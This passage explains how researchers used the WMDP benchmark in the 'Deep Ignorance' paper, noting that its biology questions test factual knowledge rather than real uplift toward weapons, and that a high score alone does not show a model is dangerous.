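Several of the researchers behind the paper work at the UK AI Security Institute, so this is a documented use of WMDP by a government institute's researchers. They used it for research, not to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. The researchers stress that the biology questions test factual knowledge and don't directly measure the ability to help with a biological attack, which may also require a model to interpret images or use tools. They mention harder tests that include images, and exercises in which people try to plan an attack with a model's help.

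Developers' decisions about release depend on this broader kind of evidence. *Deep Ignorance* quotes statements from 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about biological and chemical risks. Anthropic, for example, couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. To test this, a developer has to find out what people can do with the model that they couldn't do without it, which a percentage of correct answers doesn't measure.

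WMDP is useful for such a decision mainly when a model scores low, since a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The benchmark also does little to distinguish strong models, because GPT-4 already answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024.
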